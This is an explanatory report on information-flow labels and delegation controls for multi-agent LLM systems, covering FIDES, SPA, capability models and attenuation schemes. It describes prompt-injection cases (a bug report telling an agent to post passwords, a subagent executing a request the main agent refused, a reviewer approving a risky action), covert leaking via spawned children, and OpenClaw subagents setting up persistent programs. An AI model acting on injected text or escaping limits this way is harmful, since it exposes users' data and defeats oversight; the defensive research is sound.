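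Across the nine graphs, loss fell as density, the share of possible links that exist, rose. The rank correlation was −0.96, where −1 would mean that the order by density was exactly the reverse of the order by loss. Loss also rose with the average number of links a message must cross between two agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. In a sparse graph, more messages must pass through agents that have no use for them. A sensitive message leaves its label on every agent it passes through, and a harmless message picks up the labels those agents already have.

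Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced loss, because each agent handled fewer calls and its label applied to less of the work. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents instead of spreading them across agents reduced loss in every arrangement. The six-agent system already does this by keeping all personal data with Records.

However, more links mean more to monitor. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 two-way links and a mesh of 20 has 190, whereas a ring grows only from 5 links to 20. The sparse graphs that are easiest to monitor also spread labels furthest. Gregory and colleagues suggest a compromise, a sparser random graph that came close to the mesh and that they expected to need 70% fewer links. But the graph they tested had a density of 0.7, so it had only 30% fewer.

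The correlation is strong, but it comes from only nine graphs, with one example of each random kind. The loss measure is also a rough guide to how much work an organisation would lose. In the software pipeline, Coder and Reviewer can handle confidential data without any problem, so counting their tool calls as losses exaggerates the harm, but a single refusal at Publisher can waste the whole task. The simulation also had no trust labels, and those labels caused most of the failures for Girrens and Wang's agent.

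All nine graphs also had two-way links and a path between every pair of agents, so a missing link only made messages take a longer route. In the six-agent graph, missing links can also prevent a label from reaching an agent at all, as they do with Records' label and Reader.

This suggests that adding direct links only where a longer route already exists can reduce label creep without making more pairs reachable. For example, a link from Reader to Coder would leave the number of reachable pairs at 14. A web page that Coder needed could then arrive labeled public, even if Planner had already read a customer record. But hostile text would also reach Coder without passing through Planner. A shortcut should never bypass an agent whose job is to check what passes, as a link from Coder to Publisher would.

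Even the ideal graph lost some tool calls to the high-sensitivity label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that better design can't replace declassification.

### A relay keeps labels apart and an orchestrator merges them

The star did worst of the three partly because its central agent remembered the messages it had passed on. After one sensitive message went through, every later message left with the high-sensitivity label. A relay at the centre would avoid this. If it held a web page from Reader and a customer record from Records, it could deliver the page labelled public and untrusted and the record labelled confidential and trusted, because neither affects the other.

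Under the simulation's rules, a star with a relay at its centre should have no more loss than a mesh, because no message would pass through another agent's memory. The operator would have to guard 5 network connections instead of 10, but the policy would be no simpler. The relay's list could still contain up to 20 one-way links among the five agents, and somebody would have to decide whether to permit each one.

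Labels give the relay more to get right. It has to keep the messages and their labels separate, as DStar's exporters do, and track each agent's label, including the labels on tool results that reach the agent by another route. Adding a language model to the relay, for example to summarise long messages, would remove its advantage. A summary of several messages would need the join of all their labels.

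An orchestrator reads messages into one context, and anything in that context can affect what it writes next. Even if it appears to copy a public message word for word, a confidential message may have influenced the decision to send that copy. So everything the orchestrator sends must carry the join of the labels on everything it has read. Planner is the orchestrator in the six-agent graph, which is why its label becomes confidential and untrusted.

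Web servers on Asbestos had the same problem. A server that handled requests from many users would soon collect every user's labels and be unable to reply to any user. Efstathopoulos and colleagues solved this by dividing the server into event processes, each with its own memory and labels for one user. Each user then took about 1.5 pages of memory, far less than a separate copy of the server would.

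An organisation could similarly run Planner in a fresh context for each task. A task that used only web pages would stay public, and a task that used only customer records would stay trusted. This would keep one task's labels from affecting the next, but a task that used both sources would still produce confidential, untrusted output.

Planner could also tell the relay to forward a stored message that Planner has not read. The contents would then stay out of Planner's context, and the message could keep most of its original protection. But Planner's choice of message can still carry information. If Planner has read a customer record and can choose which of eight public messages to forward, each choice can reveal up to three bits of the record. A strict system would add Planner's label to the forwarded message, while a more lenient one could accept the small leak and limit how often Planner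 may choose.

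## How well do label systems built for language-model agents work?

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and any token already in its context may influence the next one. The safe assumption is therefore that everything an agent writes carries the labels of everything it has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this assumption hinders agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Attackers can hide instructions in the data that the agent reads during these tasks.

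With no attacker present, requiring an ordinary GPT-4o agent to obey such labels cut its completion rate from 75% to 37% on workspace tasks, from 99% to 38% on banking tasks and from 93% to 20% on Slack tasks. The rate did not fall on travel tasks, where the policy let the agent use many tools even after it had read untrusted text. Most label systems for agents are designed to recover the lost tasks without giving up the protection.

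### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a planning model chooses the actions and has the tools. Ordinary software stores untrusted content in variables and shows the planning model only their names. If a task requires reading the content, a second model reads it in isolation, with no tools. A hostile email can still make the second model give a wrong answer, but it can't make that model send anything.

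CaMeL, a system from 2025, builds on this pattern. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the planning model turns the user's request into a program, and the isolated model interprets the untrusted results while the program runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy about those records. These policies can express more than a comparison of labels, but the protection then depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

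Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, hides a result only if reading it would make the planner's label more restrictive. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and add any meeting they request to the calendar. FIDES can do this in five steps:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES puts the untrusted text in a variable.
2. The planner has the isolated model determine whether the emails request a meeting, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
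3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If it is "yes", the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The answer in step 3 is still untrusted, but FIDES also records its type. A yes or no gives an attacker only one bit of influence over the planner, which the operator may accept. But twenty such answers can distinguish about a million cases. The attacker can still choose the meeting's date and guests, because those come from the email.

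FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls that the agent actually made, and write *d*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *d*<sub>2</sub> if two sets of stored data differ only in their secrets. Then

*d*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *d*<sub>2</sub> implies *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ≈ *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>).

The guarantee is that running the same calls on different secrets would leave the same public data. However, a secret may change which calls the agent makes, and someone who can watch the calls may then learn the secret. For example, Planner might request a refund page only after a complaint. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because noninterference would rule out nearly every public action after the agent had used a tool that might read something private. The guarantee also assumes that incoming data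 is labeled correctly.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o and no attack.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for the unprotected one. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. GPT-4o and o1 are both old, and some of the failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names, which current models would probably do less often. Other failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, but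 the policy blocks any payment triggered by an untrusted file, however good the model is.

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its checks off, and never with the checks on. AgentDojo counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers excluded them after inspecting them. Across the systems they tested, the excluded cases included calls that the policy had blocked, but also actions that the policy allowed and attacks that only altered a text, so an attacker could still have some influence without breaking the policy. The researchers also marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, and no real operator has a list of those fields. The tested version did not restrict the isolated model to typed answers, so the one-bit limit rests on the design and was not tested. The researchers did not optimise FIDES for speed,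 and each question to the isolated model adds another step.

### Fixing the plan in advance

FIDES still chooses its next action as results come in. In SPA, the system Girrens and Wang built, the planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan language has six kinds of step: fetching a stored result, calling a tool, querying an isolated model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. A checker traces the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break the policy. An interpreter then runs an accepted plan exactly as written. The planner can't retry after a failure, because repeated attempts would let hostile data influence the plan through error messages.

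Fixing an agent's plan in advance doesn't by itself protect it from tampered data. If an agent plans to fetch an invoice, extract the account number and pay that account, an attacker can divert the money by changing the number, without hiding any instructions in the invoice. Labels prevent this because the invoice is labelled untrusted and the payment tool requires trusted input. The checker therefore rejects the plan before the agent fetches the invoice, even if the invoice is genuine.

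SPA's rules also cover decisions. Every step inside a branch takes on the label of the condition that led there, so the refund page in the earlier example would count as confidential. Because the check happens before the tools run, a refusal can't reveal anything about data the tools haven't read yet.

With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, the fixed plan without label checks let through 4 of 949 attacks. Adding the checks stopped those four, but the checker also rejected about half of all plans, so the agent completed only a little over half as many tasks. These results probably understate the value of labels, because AgentDojo's attacks rely mainly on injected instructions, which a fixed plan already handles, and seldom on false data like that in the invoice example.

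SPA also lets an agent use earlier results without exposing the planner to them. The planner sees a description of each stored result, such as its format and purpose, while the contents keep their label and stay hidden until a plan retrieves them. To test this, Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests. With label checks off, hiding the contents from the planner reduced task completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%. Turning the checks on cut completion to 35.3%.

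### Dropping the labels of inputs that did not matter

Planner may have read a customer record yesterday that has nothing to do with today's spelling correction. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to drop such labels. The system first runs the model on everything and keeps the answer to itself. It then tests whether the model would still find that answer likely without the more restricted documents. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the probabilities that the model gives to the *n* tokens of the answer, its perplexity is

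(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>,

and a higher value means a more surprising answer. If removing the documents raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance *λ*, the system leaves them out, runs the model again and returns only the new answer, with the label of the documents that remain.

The second run makes this safe, even though the influence test is only an estimate that a hostile document might distort. If the system wrongly drops a document that mattered, the new answer gets worse, but its label is still correct because the model produced that answer without the document. A small leak remains because the system looked at the restricted documents when deciding whether to leave them out. With two possible labels, that decision can reveal at most one bit per answer.

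Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models. In one test, each question came with 14 short documents, which form 16,384 possible subsets. The method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of questions, while asking the larger model which documents it had used worked for only 13%. News articles were harder: the smaller model found a better label in 57% of the cases where one was possible, and 23% of its improvements left out something the answer needed. In a set of 40 short agent conversations, the method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases.

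Using two labels adds roughly one scoring pass and one run. With many labels that can't be ranked against each other, the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of documents, though it never exceeds the number of labels in the lattice.

In the six-agent example, this method would let the spelling correction reach Publisher. Planner could rewrite the task without the web page and the customer record, and the new message would be public and trusted. Coder and Reviewer would have to do the same before Publisher could accept the result. The method can't help when the task needs the web page.

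### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, geometric information flow, for measuring how much each part of the input affects a model's output. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers, and the method estimates how far the next token's probabilities would move if the numbers for one passage changed slightly. If the probabilities barely move, little information flows from that passage to the output.

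The calculation combines three matrices. *J* describes how small changes to the passage alter the model's internal state, *W* turns that state into a score for each possible next token, and *F* measures how changes in the scores affect the probabilities. Together they give

*M* = *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*<sup>⊤</sup>*FWJ*,

and the score for a passage, with random changes of variance *τ*, is

GIF = ½ log det(*I* + *τM*).

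Štorek and colleagues proved that if the model behaves smoothly near the input, the true flow of information is at most this score plus an error that shrinks faster than *τ* as *τ* approaches zero. A computer checked the proof.

This guarantee is narrower than an operator needs because it concerns tiny changes to numbers, whereas replacing "no complaint" with "complaint" is a large jump. A passage could have almost no effect when changed slightly and still decide the outcome when replaced. In one of the paper's examples, a home address that never appeared in the output scored zero, but that doesn't prove a different address would have produced the same output. Calculating the exact score for whole tasks also requires too much computation, so the working system estimates it from random samples and uses it mainly to rank passages.

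The method works fairly well as a ranking. The tests covered six open models on AgentDojo, on a second benchmark of injection attacks called MSB, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether browser agents leak private details. They measured how often a run that broke the rules scored higher than one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the 50 highest-ranked tokens, the method averaged 0.91 on AgentDojo, 0.92 on MSB and 0.75 on AgentDAM. A rival method based on the model's attention reached 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57. These figures overstate how well both methods work, because the scoring was based on prior knowledge of which tokens were private or came from an attacker.

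In a more realistic test, a judging model saw only the one to three passages with the most influence on each action and decided whether to allow it. It did about as well as, or better than, the same judge reading the whole record, and showing it only one passage cut its token use by 63–73% on the two injection benchmarks. But a judging model puts a language model back into the trusted computing base. The test also used the benchmarks' standard attacks, which weren't written to keep the influence score low. The study measured detection but not how many tasks an agent would complete with this system blocking its actions. For now, the score seems better suited to choosing what a reviewer should look at than to removing labels automatically.

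### FIDES in Microsoft's software

Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents. In June 2026 the feature was experimental and available only in Python. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but labels its contents private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the attack fails even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

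A developer can have FIDES block a forbidden call, ask a person to approve it, or only track labels to find out how much it would have blocked. Tracking labels is a sensible way to start because the checks stopped many tasks on AgentDojo. Approval is riskier because people who see many requests tend to stop reading them, and FIDES does not yet give them much detail about why a call needs approval.

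If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES cautiously treats its results as untrusted, but it also treats them as public. An unlabelled tool that reads the customer database would therefore pass addresses to Publisher's tools as public data, unless something else in the context was private. An operator with confidential data should change the public default to private.

FIDES also runs inside the agent's own program, as a layer around its tool calls. It can block a call to a shell, but once it allows one, it can't monitor which connections the shell opens. The sandbox and network rules still have to control those.

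Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experiments with carrying labels between programs. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results, and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot can track them. The server marks content from private repositories as trusted, so hostile text that an employee had copied into one would be marked as trusted too. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels when a server supplies none. Somebody has to write a labelling function and choose or write a policy for each tool, so the work grows with the number of tools.

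Labels in these experiments can list the people who may read something. Suppose Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures, and another from Marco asking about them. Anything based on both emails gets the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send it to Marco by itself. If Priya had copied Marco in, he would be on both lists and the reply could go out. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel is looser. It skips the comparison if the agent has read nothing untrusted, because then no injection can have caused the disclosure. The agent could still post the sales figures by mistake.

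### Labels in a group of agents

AgentDojo and the other benchmarks test one agent at a time, so their results provide little evidence about how labels spread through a group. Some of the methods are easy to apply to groups, though. In the six-agent system, Reader could serve as the isolated model if the relay accepted only typed answers from it, such as a version number or a yes or no. An instruction on a web page then couldn't reach Planner as text, but Planner also wouldn't receive summaries of what Reader found.

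Hiding text in variables works less well between agents. Planner can pass Coder a variable's name without reading its contents, but Coder usually has to read a bug report to fix the bug. Coder's label then rises, and Publisher will still refuse the result. Hiding the text keeps Planner free for other tasks, but someone still has to endorse the code.

Maris places monitors inside the conversations of agents built with AutoGen or LangGraph, two common frameworks for multi-agent software. Unlike a packet filter, a monitor in that position can check a message before another agent reads it and identify which agents are in each conversation. But the framework becomes part of the trusted computing base. If Coder can run its own programs in the same process, it may be able to change the monitor, so each agent's code should run outside that process.

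SEAgent deals with the confused deputy problem, in which a program with special rights misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. A list of permitted links can't catch this. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to access the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

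Among the six agents, Publisher is an obvious deputy because it can change the website. A hostile page might persuade Reader to request an extra paragraph on the home page, and the request could pass through Planner, Coder and Reviewer in permitted messages. Publisher would make the change with its own valid credentials, so a monitor that checks only who makes the call would not detect the problem.

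SEAgent applies mandatory access control, in which system-wide rules override whatever an individual agent would allow. It checks actions against a graph of how information has moved between agents and tools. A monitor can use such a graph to trace Publisher's action back to the web page and refuse it. But a useful correction based on a web page has the same history, so someone still has to decide which steps, such as a passed test or a person's approval, are enough to make the change trustworthy.

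Language-based control puts the label rules into the programming language that coordinates the agents. The isolated model in the dual-model pattern gets no tools, which is safe but limits it to answering questions, and in Microsoft's version it answers only once. Under language-based control, a subagent that reads untrusted text can keep its tools as long as each call obeys the label rules. For example, it could search a public archive but not send email. Deciding which rights to give the subagent is a separate matter of delegation.

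### Agents that expose only their messages

Some organisations will want to include a proprietary agent that runs on its vendor's servers. The operator can't see that agent's instructions, its memory or the tools it uses, but can label every message sent to or from the agent.

The safe label for an outgoing message is the join of the labels on everything the agent has received so far and everything it might have read elsewhere. Microsoft suggests a similar rule for tools that provide no labels. It assumes that any of the inputs may appear in the result, and treats the result as untrusted if the tool can reach the outside world and as private if the tool requires a login. By that rule, a proprietary agent that can browse the web never produces trusted output. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, the operator can't lower its secrecy label, because nobody outside the vendor can confirm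 that it has erased anything.

Siddiqui and colleagues' method works with models available only through a vendor's interface, but its test of influence needs the probability of each token, which an agent that exposes only messages doesn't provide. Running such an agent twice could help. The operator can skip the test, give a fresh copy of the agent only the public messages, and use that copy's answer if it is good enough. This is safe only if the copy retains nothing from the first run and the first run has not already sent an email or changed a file.

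A small open model can also stand in for a closed one when measuring influence. Štorek and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave nearly the same detection results on AgentDojo as the 120-billion-parameter model that produced the runs. But their small model had access to the full record, including the results of every tool call. With a proprietary agent, it would have only the visible messages, so a low score might just mean that the influence came from something hidden.

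Limiting what the agent receives is more reliable. If a task involves a customer's address but the agent doesn't need it, the relay can replace the address with a placeholder and restore the address when the finished message goes to an approved recipient. If the agent needs the address, the operator has to treat sending it as disclosure to the vendor, because labels can't control what happens to it on the vendor's servers.

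## What happens to the graph when agents create other agents?

So far the graph has had six fixed agents, but Planner might create a subagent to sort bug reports, and Coder might create five more to run tests, all within a minute and with nobody watching. The relay's list has no entries for these new agents. If the relay refuses every message to or from them, they are useless, so the operator needs a rule that gives each one its links. The rule has to work after any number of creations, in any order, even if an attacker controls the agents doing the creating.

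### Can an algorithm check such a rule?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem for ordinary programs. Their model starts with a table of permissions like Anderson's and adds commands that change it. A command may test whether certain rights are present, and then carries out a fixed list of operations. The operations can enter or delete a right, and create or destroy a subject (an active program) or an object (such as a file). In their notation, a rule that lets an agent create a child and exchange messages with it looks like this:

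```
command CREATE_CHILD(parent, child)
  create subject child
  enter send into (parent, child)
  enter send into (child, parent)
end
```

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can give an agent a particular right it did not have before. For example, an operator might ask whether Records can ever gain the right to send messages to Reader.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. The commands contain no loops, but creating subjects gives them unlimited storage. Each new subject can serve as another cell on the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The commands can carry out the machine's steps by moving rights around the table, so that a right can leak exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide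 whether any given machine halts.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. Neither error invalidated the main result. They also proved that the question is still undecidable when asked about one particular subject and one particular object, as in the operator's question about Records and Reader.

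People can still verify a particular rule. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to one with the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can write a particular grammar and prove that it isn't. The practical response is to choose a rule simple enough to analyse.

The simplest restriction is to forbid creation. If the only right is permission to send, six agents can have only 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) different graphs, and a computer can work out which of them the commands can produce. Limiting each command to one operation also makes the question decidable. This version is NP-complete, as shown in a proof that Tripunitara and Li corrected, so a proposed leak is easy to verify, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large system. Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are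 "not terribly realistic". They would rule out the command above, because creating a child and giving it even one link takes two operations.

A more useful restriction is to fix the ways rights can spread. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. In their take-grant model, an agent with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and an agent with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Agents can also give up rights and create any number of new nodes.

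Creation has a surprising effect here. Suppose Planner has a take right over Coder and may read a customer file, while Coder has no rights over Planner. It looks as if rights can move only from Coder to Planner, but these steps move one the other way:

1. Coder creates a helper, over which it has both take and grant rights.
2. Planner takes from Coder the right to grant things to the helper.
3. Planner grants the helper the right to read the customer file.
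4. Coder takes that right from the helper.

If every node is an active agent, an agent can obtain a right whenever a chain of take and grant links, followed in either direction, joins it to an agent that has the right. A simple search of the graph finds such chains quickly. This test assumes that every agent along the chain will cooperate, which is a sensible worst case when an injection can spread. However, an agent with a grant right can pass on everything it has, so the model can't express a rule such as "Planner may give Coder access to the repository but never to customer data".

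### Object capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, applied this idea to programs that different people have written and that need to cooperate without damaging each other. In an object-capability system, one object can send a message to another only if it holds a reference to it. Translated to agents, a link can arise in only four ways:

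- Initial conditions: the link existed when the system started.
- Creation: an agent that creates another gets a link to it.
- Endowment: the creator gives the new agent links that the creator already has.
- Introduction: an agent with links to two others sends one of them its link to the other.

Two groups of agents with no links between them therefore stay separate, whatever new agents they create. An organisation could rely on this to keep its payroll agents apart from its website agents, as long as nothing outside the capability system, such as a shared file, connects them.

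The guarantee is much weaker inside a connected group, because an agent can send another agent a link to itself. If Reader's message to Planner includes a link back to Reader, Planner can then send Reader a customer's address. After a few more such messages, all 30 links among the six agents could exist. Keeping the graph one-way therefore requires a relay that blocks agents from passing links to each other in messages. New links then arise only when an agent creates a child.

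### A rule that adds no reachable pairs

One rule for children is easy to analyse. A child may exchange messages with its parent. It may also send to any agent its parent may send to, and receive from any agent that may send to its parent. If the parent is *p*, the child is *c* and *E* is the set of links before the child existed, every new link has one of these forms:

- (*p*, *c*) or (*c*, *p*)
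- (*c*, *v*), where (*p*, *v*) is in *E*
- (*u*, *c*), where (*u*, *p*) is in *E*

In any chain of links between two older agents, *a* and *b*, we can replace *c* with *p* wherever it appears. A link (*c*, *v*) becomes (*p*, *v*), and a link (*u*, *c*) becomes (*u*, *p*), both of which were already in *E*. Links between parent and child become steps from *p* to itself, which can be deleted. The result is a permitted chain from *a* to *b* in the old graph, so if *a* can reach *b* after the creation, it could reach *b* before. Repeating the argument for each creation covers grandchildren and any number of later generations.

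If Planner creates a helper with every link the rule allows, the number of links doubles from 5 to 10, but the original six agents still have 14 reachable pairs. If somebody also let the helper send to Reader, a customer's address could travel from Records through Planner and the helper to Reader, and from there to the web.

Each child agent must have only one parent. If Records and Reader both exchange messages with the same spelling helper, information can pass from Records to Reader through it. A pool of reusable workers creates the same problem unless the platform fully resets each worker between jobs.

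Counting reachable pairs can also fail to show that a check can be bypassed. Reviewer's child could receive code from Coder and send it straight to Publisher, so the code would no longer have to pass through Reviewer. This adds no new reachable pair, because Coder could already reach Publisher through Reviewer. The children of an agent that checks messages should communicate only with that agent.

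The rule doesn't limit how many agents exist. If each agent may create ten children, and descent is limited to three generations, one agent can have 1,110 descendants. Reid and colleagues list replicating populations of agents as one of the system-level failures relevant to AI safety. Even harmless children cost money to run and make the system harder to monitor.

More agents can also send more messages. A single sender would need over four hours to leak a 256-bit key through the relay's covert channel of one bit per minute. If the sender creates 100 children and each gets its own message slot, together they could leak the key in about three minutes. The relay should therefore count messages from an agent and its descendants against one shared allowance.

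Finally, a label can be lost when an agent creates a child. Once Planner is labeled confidential and untrusted, the task it gives a helper should carry the same label, but a platform might label the helper public and trusted because its context is new. The helper could then pass the customer's address to Coder labeled as public and trusted, and the monitor would let the address continue to Publisher. A child should start with the label its parent has at the moment of creation, even if the task looks empty, because the parent's decision to create it can also reveal information.

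### What children inherit in OpenClaw

Some popular software does not restrict children in this way. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, tested OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent platform, against a formal model of agents that create other agents. In the model, the agents form a tree with a main agent at the root. Each has a role and a set of capabilities, such as creating or stopping other agents. A child may inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. The researchers proposed three invariants, which are conditions that should always hold:

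- A child has access to no more of its parent's memory than its memory setting allows.
- A child can use only the tools and services assigned to its role.
- Only an agent's parent or the main agent can stop it, unless somebody has explicitly authorised another agent to do so.

OpenClaw broke all three. It also had a fourth kind of flaw, in which agents worked from outdated information.

| Flaw | What happened in the test | Proposed repair |
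|---|---|---|
| Children inherit too much memory | A subagent created to tell jokes followed a file-reading rule that the researchers had given only to the main agent | Copy only the parts of memory that the child's role permits |
| Roles don't limit tools | A subagent ran a disguised program and set it to start again at login | Fix each child's tools in a registry when the parent creates it |
| Agents use outdated information | The main agent recorded a shared file as safe while a subagent changed it | Keep a log of changes and check it before each action |
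| Siblings can stop each other | One subagent stopped another that was still working | Let a subagent stop only its own children |

The memory flaw matters most for containment. If child agents inherit all of the main agent's memory, one instruction injected into that memory reaches every descendant. Deleting the instruction from the main agent doesn't remove it from children already running. Cai and colleagues argue the point about deletion from OpenClaw's design, and their test of outdated information used a shared file rather than inherited memory.

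The flaws reappeared with models from five other vendors, so changing the model is unlikely to fix them. The tests show that OpenClaw did not block the harmful actions, but they don't show how often an injection from outside would cause them. The study reports no success rates, and the researchers had switched on command-line access and given some of the harmful instructions directly to the subagents.

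Two other platforms, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better in some respects. They start each subagent from a limited prompt for its role, so it inherits less. They also don't offer the long-lived conversational subagents that let one sibling stop another. But neither platform strictly limits tools by role, and a correction to the parent doesn't reach a child that is already running. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so it could disappear as the platforms add features.

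The proposed registry would prevent a parent agent from granting a child rights the parent lacks, and nobody could change the child's rights after creation. The log of changes is weaker if the child's model has to decide how to handle an outdated entry. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the platform refuses the action. Their published check looks only for revoked information, so it would need an extension to catch the changed file in their example. They explain how each repair should work but give no test results.

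### Delegation can raise the authority of injected text

Limiting what a subagent inherits isn't enough if its task came from an attacker. Developers train models to follow a user's messages more readily than text from a file, web page or tool. But when an agent delegates a task, the software running it often presents the task to the subagent as a user message, even though another model wrote it. Hostile text that the parent agent copied from a file then reaches the subagent with a user's authority.

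*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six coding-agent products with 13 harmful goals, such as stealing data or running an attacker's code. With no restrictions on the agents' actions, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all six products. Three of the products can also have a model review risky actions, and the attacks still achieved every goal with this review turned on. In one case, the main agent recognised a request as malicious and refused it, but a subagent carried out the same request when it arrived as a delegated task. The reviewing model rated the action as high risk but approved it because the user appeared to have asked for it.

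Once attacks had raised text to the level of a user message, they succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. That figure doesn't account for the chance of raising the text in the first place, so a complete attack could succeed much less often. He and colleagues found the same weakness in saved goals and scheduled tasks, which can also bring old text back as a new user message.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, a subagent forged a sender label inside its text. Here no forgery is needed, because the product itself gives the text a higher rank. In information-flow control terms, delegation has endorsed the text without anyone's approval. The task should keep the label of its original source, and the subagent and any reviewer should be able to see that no person wrote it. The subagent may still follow the hostile instruction, so its rights also need a hard limit.

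### Four ways to limit delegated rights

Attenuation sets that limit by allowing delegated rights to be narrower than the giver's own but never wider. Four designs from 2026 apply attenuation to agents in different ways.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, put every delegation through a central monitor. Each grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the data labels *L*, operations *O* and destinations *S* it covers, and a depth *d* that limits further delegation. The monitor creates a child's grant only if the child's purpose falls within the parent's and

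*L*<sub>child</sub> ⊆ *L*<sub>parent</sub>, *O*<sub>child</sub> ⊆ *O*<sub>parent</sub>, *S*<sub>child</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>parent</sub>, *d*<sub>child</sub> < *d*<sub>parent</sub>.

An agent that is allowed to read, rewrite and send a confidential contract could create a formatting agent that is only allowed to rewrite the contract and return it to the user. If the formatting agent follows a malicious instruction in the contract and tries to send text to an outside address, the monitor blocks the message.

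In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's *AGENTCAP* (2026), a parent agent signs a token for its child, and a gateway verifies the whole chain of signatures before each tool call. The child's token covers the same action and resource as the parent's. Its lifetime and number of calls can't exceed the parent's, and its remaining delegation depth must be smaller. The published rule compares one child with its parent at a time, so by itself it would allow a parent with 10 calls to give five children 10 calls each. An operator should also check the total across all children.

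CAPMAS, which Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) developed, lets a parent narrow a token without contacting anyone. It uses Macaroons, an existing type of token with a chain of signatures. A central identity provider starts the chain with a secret key and a request number. Each agent then adds a restriction *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and replaces the old signature *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> with

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>).

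HMAC is a keyed function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A child agent can therefore add another restriction to the token it receives, but it can't recover the earlier signature it would need to remove one. The parent keeps its own broader token for other tasks.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds attenuation into the agent's identity credential. A child's credential lists a subset of the parent's permissions, expires no later than the parent's, and stays within the same customer account. A registry issues the credential, and local software that the agent can't alter protects the private key.

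| Design | What can shrink | How delegation works | What revocation affects | Main measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | Purpose, labels, operations, destinations, depth | The central monitor creates the grant | The agent and all its descendants | Leaks fell from 38 to 9 in 45 attacked workflows |
| AGENTCAP | Number of calls, lifetime, depth | The parent signs a token under a central policy | Every token further down the chain | Attack success with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo fell from 33.2% to zero |
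| CAPMAS | Permissions and lifetime | The parent narrows its token offline | The whole request | Adding a restriction took 0.01 ms, compared with 0.30 ms for a standard token exchange |
| InterSAGE | Permissions, lifetime, depth | The registry issues a credential | The agent and all its descendants | None |

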